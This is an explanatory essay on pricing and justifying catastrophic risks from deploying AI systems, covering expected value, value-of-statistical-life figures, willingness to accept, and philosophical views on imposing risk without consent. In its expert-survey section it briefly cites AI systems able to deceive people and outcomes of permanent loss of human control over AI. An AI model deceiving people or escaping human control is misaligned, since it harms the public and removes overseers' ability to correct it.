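# Compensation and risk acceptance for catastrophic AI deployment risks

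## Who gains from deploying an AI system and who bears the risk

Deploying an AI system means putting it into use, whether by releasing it to the public, giving selected customers access or running it inside the company that built it. A powerful system can speed up research, make goods cheaper and take over tedious work. It may also carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass deaths, economy-wide loss or even human extinction. Usually one company decides whether to deploy the system, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision.

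Other technologies pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A dam or a nuclear plant endangers neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Societies have dealt with this partly by limiting the risk and partly with money, through extra pay for dangerous jobs, damages after an accident, and insurance to make sure the damages are paid. How far these arrangements can work for AI depends on who gains from a deployment and how much others could lose.

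### The parties to the decision

The company that develops an AI system earns revenue and gains ground on its rivals, but it faces lawsuits and a ruined reputation if the deployment goes badly. Its investors share in the profits without limit and can lose no more than they invested. Customers get a tool they think is worth its price, but they are often the first to suffer when it fails.

Regulators can take credit for growth and tax revenue, but they also take the blame for disasters and for holding back useful systems. Some can restrict a system even after its release. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models the AI company Anthropic had already released, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

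The uninvolved public is everyone who does not build, fund or use the system. They may benefit from new medicines and lower prices, or lose their savings or their lives, without having agreed to the risk. People not yet born could inherit a richer world or never exist, and they cannot be asked for their consent.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable seven groups are to 24 risks from AI and how much responsibility each group bears. Users and the affected public received median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, developers typically 3 to 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data mostly 2. For responsibility, the experts gave 4 to 5 to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but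 only 2 to 3 to the affected public. The ratings cover everyday harms such as loss of privacy as well as catastrophes, so they are only a loose guide to the extreme cases. In an extinction, the developer's staff and shareholders would die with everyone else, although they would have collected most of the profits beforehand. The seven groups did not include people not yet born.

An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" in a September 2026 City AM article, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the company who was speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue despite the risks.

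### A worked example

Suppose that if an AI system is released, society has a 99% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 1% chance of losing $99 trillion. This example is far simpler than any real decision, but it is enough to show the difficulties.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the example release the two halves cancel exactly:

0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99

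The expected gain and the expected loss are both $0.99 trillion, so the expected value is zero. A decision-maker who cares only about expected value would deploy if the probability of catastrophe were below 1% and refuse if it were above 1%. This cut-off risk is G / (G + L) for a gain G and a loss L, here 1/100.

Small errors in the estimated probability matter a great deal. The release has an expected net gain of $0.5 trillion if the true risk is 0.5%, but an expected net loss of $1 trillion if it is 2%. A developer would not quickly learn from experience which figure is right, because all of the harm in this example comes from one unlikely but very large loss. A developer that made ten such releases, each with an independent 1% risk, would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, so ten successes in a row would be only weak evidence that the risk was below 1%.

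Expected value also leaves out who gains and who loses. Most of the $99 trillion would be an external cost, a harm to people other than the decision-maker. This is the main reason a firm and its society can reach different conclusions about the same release.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe this with a utility function, which translates consumption c into well-being. A common choice is u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar stays the same if γ is 0, falls to a half if γ is 1, and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

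Curvature gives large losses more weight than their dollar amount. Suppose a society has $200 trillion to consume and shares it equally. The cut-off for the example release is still 1% when γ is 0, but it drops to about 0.7% when γ is 1 and about 0.5% when γ is 2, because the $99 trillion loss would cut into consumption that people need much more than they need the extra $1 trillion.

### Paying before or after

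Those who gain from deploying an AI system could share the gain with those who bear the risk, and the timing of the payment makes a large difference. Advance compensation pays everyone at risk for bearing it, before anyone knows whether the harm will occur, and so includes those who are never harmed. Compensation after the harm goes only to those harmed. It costs the developer nothing if no harm occurs, and the prospect of paying it gives the developer a reason to be careful.

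In the example release, the developer could give away the whole $1 trillion in advance by paying each of the world's 8.3 billion people about $120. In return, each person would face a 1% chance of losing about $11,900. Whether they would accept depends partly on how much of that loss is money and how much is danger to life. Economists price danger to life using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. If the developer instead promised to pay afterwards, it would owe $99 trillion in the bad case, far more than any company has.

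How far payment can make up for a loss depends on how large the loss is. Some losses are small enough for a firm or its insurers to pay. If a faulty system shuts down a client's factories for a week, the damages may be substantial, but a large developer can pay them and leave the client roughly where it started. The largest loss a developer can cover depends on its wealth and how much insurance it has bought.

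Other losses, such as the $99 trillion in the example, are too large for anyone to pay in full. Even if a court took everything the developer and its insurers own, the victims would receive only a small fraction of their losses. A government could add money, but with damage close to a year of world output, it would mostly be taxing some victims to compensate others. Any compensation for people who died would go to their heirs.

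After extinction, nobody is left to be paid or to bring or hear a claim, so any compensation would have to be paid in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction from several outcomes that public debate tends to group with it, including mass mortality, the collapse of states and a permanent loss of human control. For compensation purposes, mass mortality and collapse belong with the losses that nobody can pay for in full. Permanent loss of control is harder to classify, but in practice it is probably closer to extinction, because survivors might have no court or government with the power to make anyone pay.

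### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The 1% in the example is an assumption. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted gave much higher figures, but for a much milder kind of catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisational-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

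If companies and governments add no further precautions, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as systems able to deceive people or design weapons) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, and every risk remained at 5% or higher.

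A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the loss in the example release, and a series of bad cyberattacks could cause one without threatening society as a whole. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, since the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they may well be more worried than the field at large.

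A higher bar brings the numbers down sharply. Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800 million people. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
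| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's median was 62% by 2050 for a far smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Much of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from their different definitions. Some of it may also come from who answered, since specialists in a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

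AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean exceeds the median because a minority gave very high numbers; about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. The question sets no deadline, and the answers don't give a probability of extinction alone because the question also covers disempowerment that people would survive.

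Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is decent evidence against a large bias from worried respondents. It is less reassuring about expertise, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as people who had studied it. Selection can matter when nobody guards against it. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began.

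Individual specialists differ even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one prominent researcher whose P(doom) is 99% and another whose estimate is effectively zero. He found two camps among the 111 AI experts he surveyed, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that expects it to become an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. A survey of this kind cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn the arguments.

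Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, which she thinks predictions of extinction are not. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, partly agrees. He called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but conceded that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI Impacts describes its own figures as rough estimates and argues that a government is betting on a guess whether it speeds a technology up or slows it down. That seems right, and it supports using the surveys to reject the assumption that the risk is negligible, but not to treat 10% as a measurement.

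The surveys also don't directly give the risk of one deployment, because they cover all of AI over years or decades, while the 1% in the example is for a single release. Ten releases with an independent 1% risk each add up to a total risk of about 9.6%. A developer that estimates a 1% risk from its next release and a researcher who estimates a 10% risk from all future AI may therefore roughly agree. Converting the researcher's estimate into a risk per release requires assuming how many comparable releases there will be and how far their risks overlap.

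## The payment people require to bear a risk of death

People often trade small risks of death for money, though hardly anyone would accept certain death at any price. Technicians earn extra for servicing nuclear reactors, and parents decide whether a smoke alarm is worth its price. Economists use such choices to estimate how much money offsets a small risk for the person who bears it. These estimates are a starting point for pricing the deployment of a dangerous AI system, but they become unreliable as the risk grows.

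### Estimates from wages and surveys

One method compares wages. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand people in the dangerous job together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average the extra danger kills one of them. Dividing the payment by the risk gives the value of a statistical life:

$1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

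Jobs that differ in danger also differ in other ways, so researchers match the pay of many workers to the death rates in their industries and occupations, and estimate how pay rises with risk among workers with similar education and experience. These estimates are hard to get right. A dangerous job may also be dirty or far from home, in which case part of the extra pay is for the dirt or the distance. Workers may misjudge the risk. People who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate what everyone else would want.

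Surveys can reach people outside those jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The agency stresses that the $10 million is not the price of saving a particular person from certain death. The weakness of surveys is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

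### The official US values

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley) notes that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies mainly on surveys. The EPA's guidelines (2024) use 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and 5 from surveys. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, and all five from surveys are below the agency's central value of $10.7 million. The EPA concedes that the studies are old and that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error.

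Other departments use higher values than the EPA. The current version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Part of the difference from the EPA arises because the values are for different years; the transportation figure for 2022 was $12.5 million.

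Kearsley also converts the value of a life into the value of a year of life. A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounting later years by 3% a year reduces these to the equivalent of 23.1 years, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives about $611,000. The economist Kip Viscusi estimates the value of a year directly from labour-market data at $600,000 to $800,000, using the same discount rate, according to the abstract of his forthcoming paper (Legal Theory Blog, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026). The EPA advises against using such figures for now, because the usual calculation assumes that every year of life has the same value and some studies contradict this.

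Agencies have also disagreed about the value to use for children. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. It explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, two of them outside the US. Children make up roughly a fifth of the US population, so doubling their value would raise the cost of a risk to the whole country by about a fifth.

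An official value only matters if agencies use it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by its clean-air rules for fine particles and ozone. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that it would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026). A highly critical article, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), argues that later rules show it has not, and that the agency has since extended the practice to other pollutants, including sulphur dioxide. The probability of an AI catastrophe is much less certain than the harm from fine particles. A regulator that applied the same reasoning to AI would leave catastrophes out of its calculations, in effect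 valuing them at zero.

### The compensation bill for a whole country

The official values make $10 million a fairly cautious round number. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, it gives the following bill if a deployment exposes everyone to the same added risk of death:

| Added risk of death | Payment per person | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
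| 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion |

The payment for a 1% risk is more than a year's GDP per person. With Kearsley's $14.1 million, every figure would be 41% higher.

These sums are large compared with what even a very successful AI system might earn. At $10 million per life, if the $1 trillion gain in the example release all went to Americans, it would pay them for a risk of death of only about 0.03%. Divided among everyone in the world, it would come to about $120 per person, enough for a risk of about 1 in 83,000.

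If the $99 trillion loss in the example consisted entirely of deaths valued at $10 million each, about 9.9 million people would die, or 0.12% of the world's population. A 1% chance of this gives each person a risk of death of about 0.0012%, and $120 is roughly enough to compensate for it. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person would face the full 1% risk, and the same calculation gives $100,000. Applying the US value to the whole world overstates the total, since people in poorer countries generally accept less money for the same risk, but this seems unlikely to account for a difference of more than 800 times.

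### Why large risks cost disproportionately more

The table assumes that people require 100 times the payment to bear 100 times the risk. This is reasonable for small risks, but it would imply that a person accepts certain death for $10 million. The assumption fails as the risk grows because the person becomes less likely to be alive to spend the money, and because each extra dollar is worth less to them once the payment has made them richer.

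A simple equation captures both effects. Give death a value of zero and let u be the value of a year of life at a given income, all of which the person spends. Someone who accepts an immediate risk of death p in return for a permanent rise in income has a 1 − p chance of living to enjoy it. The smallest acceptable payment satisfies

(1 − p) × u(income with payment) = u(income now)

The standard utility function, c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), is negative whenever γ is above 1, which would make death better than life. Economists fix this by adding a constant, b:

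u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so c is 1 before any payment. At that point, u is the value of a year of life in units of annual consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times annual consumption. This matches a $10 million value of a statistical life for someone who spends about $72,000 a year, because $10 million spread over Kearsley's 23.1 discounted years is about $433,000 a year.

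When γ is 2, the function is u(c) = b − 1/c, and b must be 7 for today's utility to be 6. Utility stays below 7 however rich the person becomes, so the expected utility of accepting a risk of death p is always less than (1 − p) × 7. If p is 1/7 (about 14%) or more, that expected utility is below 6, and no permanent rise in income can compensate for the risk.

For any γ above 1, if a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the limit is

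1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v)

With γ equal to 3 and v equal to 6, the largest risk of death that any payment could offset is 1/13, or about 7.7%. Logarithmic utility (γ equal to 1) rises without limit as income grows, but the payments still become enormous. For a one-in-three risk of death, utility would have to rise from 6 to 9, which requires about twenty times today's income.

The next table shows the income a person would need for the rest of their life to accept a risk of death, as a multiple of their current income. The second column simply scales up the price of a small risk.

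| Risk of death | Proportional price | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.95 | 3.0 | no amount |
| 14% | 1.84 | 2.7 | 43 | no amount |
| 33% | 3.0 | 20 | no amount | no amount |

The choice of γ hardly matters at a 1% risk of death, so the $100,000 in the national bill is about right under this model. Once the risk reaches 10%, the choice of γ determines whether any payment would be enough.

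The limit also falls as the value of life rises. At the health department's figure of $611,000 per year of life, the person who spends $72,000 a year values a year of life at about 8.5 times their annual consumption. The limit for γ = 2 then drops from 14% to 10.5%. At the top of Viscusi's range, it is about 8%.

None of these limits is precise. With γ equal to 2, the curve implies that life is worse than death once consumption falls below a seventh of its present level, or about $10,000 a year in this example. With γ equal to 3, the threshold is about $20,000. Billions of people live on less than either amount and clearly want to keep living, so these curves are wrong for low incomes. They may also be wrong for very high incomes. The limit depends entirely on how much better life becomes as income rises indefinitely, and wage premiums of $1,000 provide almost no evidence about that.

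The limit also applies only to payment in income. An AI system that cured major diseases could compensate people with extra years of life, a benefit that the economist Charles Jones includes in his model of growth and extinction.

### Willingness to accept and willingness to pay

The equation gives a person's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would take on a risk. Their willingness to pay is the largest sum they would give up to remove a risk they already face, and it satisfies

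u(income − payment) = (1 − p) × u(income now)

With γ equal to 2, a person would give up 37.5% of their income for life to remove a 10% risk of death, but would want their income to rise by 200% to accept the same risk. For a 0.01% risk, the two amounts are almost identical, at about 0.06% of income. Standard theory therefore predicts a wide gap between the two amounts only when the risk is large.

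In experiments, people ask for much more to give something up than others would pay to get it, even when very little is at stake. Typically, researchers give some participants a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for, and ask others what they would pay for one. The first major meta-analysis (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found a smaller ratio of 3.28 overall, but 6.23 for environmental goods.

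Economists disagree about what causes the gap between the prices buyers offer and the prices sellers ask. Income must play some part when the stakes are high, because buyers can offer no more than they have, while sellers can ask for any amount. But income cannot explain much of the gap for an inexpensive item such as a mug.

Michael Hanemann proposed in 1991 that the gap depends on whether money can buy something similar. Money can easily replace a mug but not a ruined coastline. This fits Tunçel and Hammitt's finding that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and goods with no market. Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It predicts that people will ask more for a mug once they think of it as theirs.

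Plott and Zeiler argue instead that the gap arises because participants misunderstand the experiment. A person used to haggling may start with a high selling price even when the rules reward an honest answer. In support of this, Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps among people who had experience of valuing the good, whether in real markets or in repeated trials. Unlike Horowitz and McConnell, they also found a smaller gap when the experiment gave people a reason to state their true price. Hypothetical questions did not account for the whole gap. It is probably partly real and partly a result of poor experiments. A risk of catastrophe has features associated with large gaps, since nobody has practice in pricing one and nothing can replace what a catastrophe destroys.

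The correct measure depends on who holds the right to decide. Horowitz and McConnell use the example of land that a developer wants to build on. If the public must buy the land to preserve it, willingness to pay determines how much stays undeveloped. If the public holds the development rights, the developer must meet the public's willingness to accept, and they roughly estimate that about seven times as much land would stay undeveloped.

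Willingness to accept seems the better measure when an AI company exposes people to a danger they did not ask for. Using willingness to pay would treat the company as entitled to create the danger unless the public paid it not to. It would also make the danger look smaller where the people exposed are poor. Some people might refuse any sum, and whether payment could then justify the risk is a moral question that can't be answered with prices.

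The official values only partly measure willingness to accept. Surveys like the one in the EPA's example ask what people would pay for more safety. Wage studies measure what people accept, but only for people who chose a dangerous job and can leave it. Multiplying the $1,000 for a 0.01% risk by Tunçel and Hammitt's overall ratio would raise it to about $3,300 per person and the national bill to $1.1 trillion. Horowitz and McConnell's ratio would raise the bill to $2.4 trillion. Both figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the ratios are averages over many kinds of goods and the wage studies already include some willingness to accept. Still, they are reason to think that $340 billion is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

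### When everyone dies together

A 0.01% risk of death for every American can consist of separate risks or one shared risk. If the risks are separate, like those of road accidents, about 34,000 people die and almost everyone else is unaffected. If the risk is shared, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody dies and a 0.01% chance that all 340 million do. The expected number of deaths is 34,000 in both cases, so valuing them with the value of a statistical life gives the same total of $340 billion.

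Someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to require more compensation for a risk of dying in a shared catastrophe than for an equal risk of dying alone in an accident. But most people also care about what happens after they die. A parent who dies in an accident can leave the compensation to their children, whereas in a shared catastrophe the children die too. A catastrophe may also end the community and projects that gave the person's life much of its meaning. On the other hand, some people might find it less bad to die with their family than to leave them grieving. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether people should require more compensation for the shared risk.

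Research on attitudes to risk doesn't settle whether people require a higher payment to bear a catastrophic risk. The EPA lists eight characteristics that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary or involuntary, ordinary or catastrophic, old or new, and controllable or uncontrollable. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall on the more frightening side of all four, but people don't necessarily require more money to bear a risk they fear more. The agency reports that studies generally find that voluntariness, control and responsibility affect how people value safety, but there is no consensus on the size or even the direction of the effects. Its scientific advisers concluded in 2000 that the evidence supported adjustments for the timing of a risk, including growth in incomes over time, but not for its other characteristics, so official practice adds nothing for deaths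 that happen together.

Shulman and Thornley think preventing deaths in a catastrophe is plausibly worth more than preventing traffic deaths. They note that both the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer, which tend to be more unpleasant than deaths in accidents, and suggest that the same applies to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. They argue by analogy, without survey evidence. Because their argument concerns how people die rather than how many die at once, it would support a premium for some catastrophes but not for a quick and painless one.

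Their main calculation does not rely on a premium. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year programme of precautions against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, roughly the bottom of the transportation department's range when they wrote, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade and they discounted it by 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion.

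The 0.1 percentage point figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Using the value of a statistical life is sounder, because the change in each person's risk is small enough for proportional pricing to work. By the same arithmetic, a release that raised this year's chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would impose a cost of at least $1.27 trillion on Americans alone, more than the $1 trillion gain in the example release.

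## Whether payment can justify a risk imposed without consent

Unlike workers who take dangerous jobs, people exposed to the risks of an AI release have agreed to neither the risk nor the payment. Even a perfect estimate of what they would accept therefore doesn't settle whether the company may release the AI. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the company must actually pay them, and whether payment would be enough to justify the risk.

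### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Cost-benefit analysis generally relies on the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever pay. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the idea to a 1930s dispute about Britain's 1846 repeal of its grain tariffs. Roy Harrod had argued that the country gained more than its landlords lost, if everyone counted equally. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no basis for that assumption. Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that they didn't need it, because it was enough that the winners could more than make up the landlords' losses.

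The example release would have a positive expected value and pass the test if its risk were 0.5% instead of 1%. It would pass even if the developer's shareholders kept the whole $1 trillion and everyone else got only the risk. The main objection to the test is that the losers gain nothing from compensation that the winners could pay but don't. This objection is older than the test. Some economists credit Vilfredo Pareto with an early version of the test, but Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that he argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if the winners actually pay it.

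Defenders of the test reply that governments apply it to thousands of policies, and that the losers from one will usually gain from others. This is plausible for roads and tariffs, but it fails for the largest catastrophes. Hansson (2004) gives the reason in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, where he argues against the related rule of maximising expected value. Good and bad luck average out over many traffic accidents, but no number of good decisions elsewhere can offset a nuclear war.

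### Nozick on payment and fear

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends strong individual rights and a minimal state but doesn't require the victim's prior consent for every harm. Sometimes nobody can know who the victim will be, or asking everyone would cost more than the act is worth. Nozick considers when a person may act anyway and pay full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

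He argues that full compensation can still be unfair because the person who acts keeps the entire benefit of the exchange. In the example release, a 0.5% risk gives each person an expected loss of about $60, while the gain is about $120 per person. A $60 payment would cover the expected loss, but someone free to refuse might have bargained for much more.

Nozick also argues that a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even with a guarantee of full payment. A person who hears that a stranger broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the stranger was lucky. But if someone then says he might break that person's arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, the person will spend the month afraid. Paying only the victims leaves everyone who was afraid but escaped harm uncompensated, and almost no one could afford to pay them too.

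Fear is an uncertain guide to AI risk. A single release with a 1% risk might alarm few people, but the total risk grows with each release. Nozick recognises that acts too safe to frighten anyone individually can be frightening together. He thinks banning them all would be too strict, but choosing which to allow seems to require a central authority. He also concedes that people who grow up around a danger might stop fearing it, which would weaken his argument. People who had become used to risky AI releases would be in just as much danger as before.

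In his account, a society can prohibit a risky act, permit it if the actor pays those harmed, or permit it if the actor pays everyone exposed. Paying only those harmed is much easier to administer. When the risk is death, he suggests that paying everyone exposed may be the next best thing to real compensation. Alternatively, people could sell the right to any payment due on their death and enjoy the money while alive. This scheme would not work for extinction because no buyer would survive to collect.

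In the example release, no developer could pay the $99 trillion after the harm, and Nozick notes that a rule permitting harm with payment in effect forbids any harm that nobody can pay for. The remaining options are to prohibit the release or to compensate everyone in advance. Nozick does not say how small a risk must be before it stops violating rights, and he doubts that there is a principled way to draw the line within a tradition in which even stealing a pin is a violation. He does say that if neighbours stop a factory from using an efficient but very dangerous process, they owe the owner nothing for the lost profit.

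### Hansson on fair systems of risk

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. Requiring everyone's consent is impractical, because any resident could then stop all driving in their town. Under the same rule, any one of the 8.3 billion people exposed to the risk of an AI release could block it.

Hansson reaches his rule by correcting simpler ones. If total benefits only had to outweigh total risks, a company could endanger one person for another's profit. If each activity had to benefit every person it endangered, nearly all technology would be impossible, since people gain nothing from most of the cars that pass them. Judging whole systems solves part of the problem, because a person who accepts danger from other drivers may drive too, and someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another. But a system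 can benefit everyone and still be unfair, as when one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore allows exposing a person to risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The 0.5% release whose shareholders keep the whole gain passes the Kaldor–Hicks test but fails this one. Paying everyone $120 would leave each person better off on average, but the arrangement might still be unfair because the risk is mostly one-sided. Drivers endanger each other, whereas very few people can expose the world to a comparable risk from AI.

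Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not define a fair share. The rule also lets a company expose people who object, as long as the system benefits them, even if they would refuse any sum for a risk of extinction.

Another approach is to consider what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions. In John Harsanyi's version, people weight each social position by the share of people who would occupy it and choose the society with the highest expected well-being. In John Rawls's, they choose the society in which the worst-off people fare best. According to the encyclopedia's entry on risk, neither version probably helps with real risks, because uncertainty about one's social position is so different from uncertainty about a technology. The difference is especially clear for extinction, which kills people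 in every position.

### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an act by whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They consider each person's objection separately. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Contractualists would not let the ten million combine their small complaints to outweigh Bob's.

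Contractualists disagree about how to apply their theory to risk. Endörfer discusses a farmer called Jeb, who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people face the same one-in-a-million risk, so about ten of them are likely to be injured this way. Supporters of the ex ante view look at each person's prospects beforehand, find the risk tiny and conclude that flying is permissible. Supporters of the ex post view consider the complaints of those eventually harmed. Because somebody will almost certainly suffer a terrible injury so that others can travel, they think flying is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

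The choice of view also affects what the airline owes. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance has the same expected value. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why Jeb should get more than his 50 cents once he is injured, and he considers leaving Jeb with only that amount callous. Supporters of the ex ante view could appeal to a general duty to help injured people. Endörfer replies that a duty generous enough to restore Jeb would make flying acceptable on the ex post view too, so the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of being less restrictive. A duty limited to emergency care would leave Jeb far worse off than he needs to be.

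On the ex post view, a complaint has full weight only if the harm is foreseeable, which Endörfer defines as a probability near one that at least one person will suffer it. When the probability is lower, he accepts that supporters of the view might discount the complaint, although they disagree about how. The table uses the simplest discount, multiplying a victim's complaint by the probability that at least one person dies.

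| Risk to the world's population | Each person's risk of death beforehand | Weight of a victim's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate accidents that kill about 99,000 people | 0.0012% | almost 100% |
| 1% chance that 9.9 million people die together | 0.0012% | 1% |
| 1% chance that everyone dies | 1% | 1% |

The two views agree in the last row because, if everyone would die together, each person's chance of being a victim equals the chance that there are any victims. Nobody would survive to profit at the victims' expense. This agreement does not show whether a 1% risk is acceptable, but a policy of accepting it repeatedly looks bad on both views. Contractualists judge general principles, and if a principle permitted 300 independent releases that each carried a 1% risk of extinction, those releases would make extinction about 95% likely.

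*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third view, which discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than the estimated risk. The two could differ greatly for AI. If a system already has a flaw that is certain to cause a catastrophe, the objective risk is close to 100% even if the developer's evidence supports an estimate of 1%. But a developer cannot apply this standard without knowing about the flaw.

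### What AI developers could pay

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. One benchmark for a windfall is annual profit above 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion today. The gain in the example release would fall short even if all of it were profit in a single year. A lower threshold would solve that problem, but the clause would still pay only if things went well, so it would improve people's prospects beforehand but give nothing to the victims of a catastrophe.

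Giving the public shares in the AI industry has a similar weakness, because the shares would probably become worthless in a catastrophe, just when people needed them most. A fund that held the shares could pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska pays its residents from its oil wealth, and dividends paid before a catastrophe would count as advance compensation.

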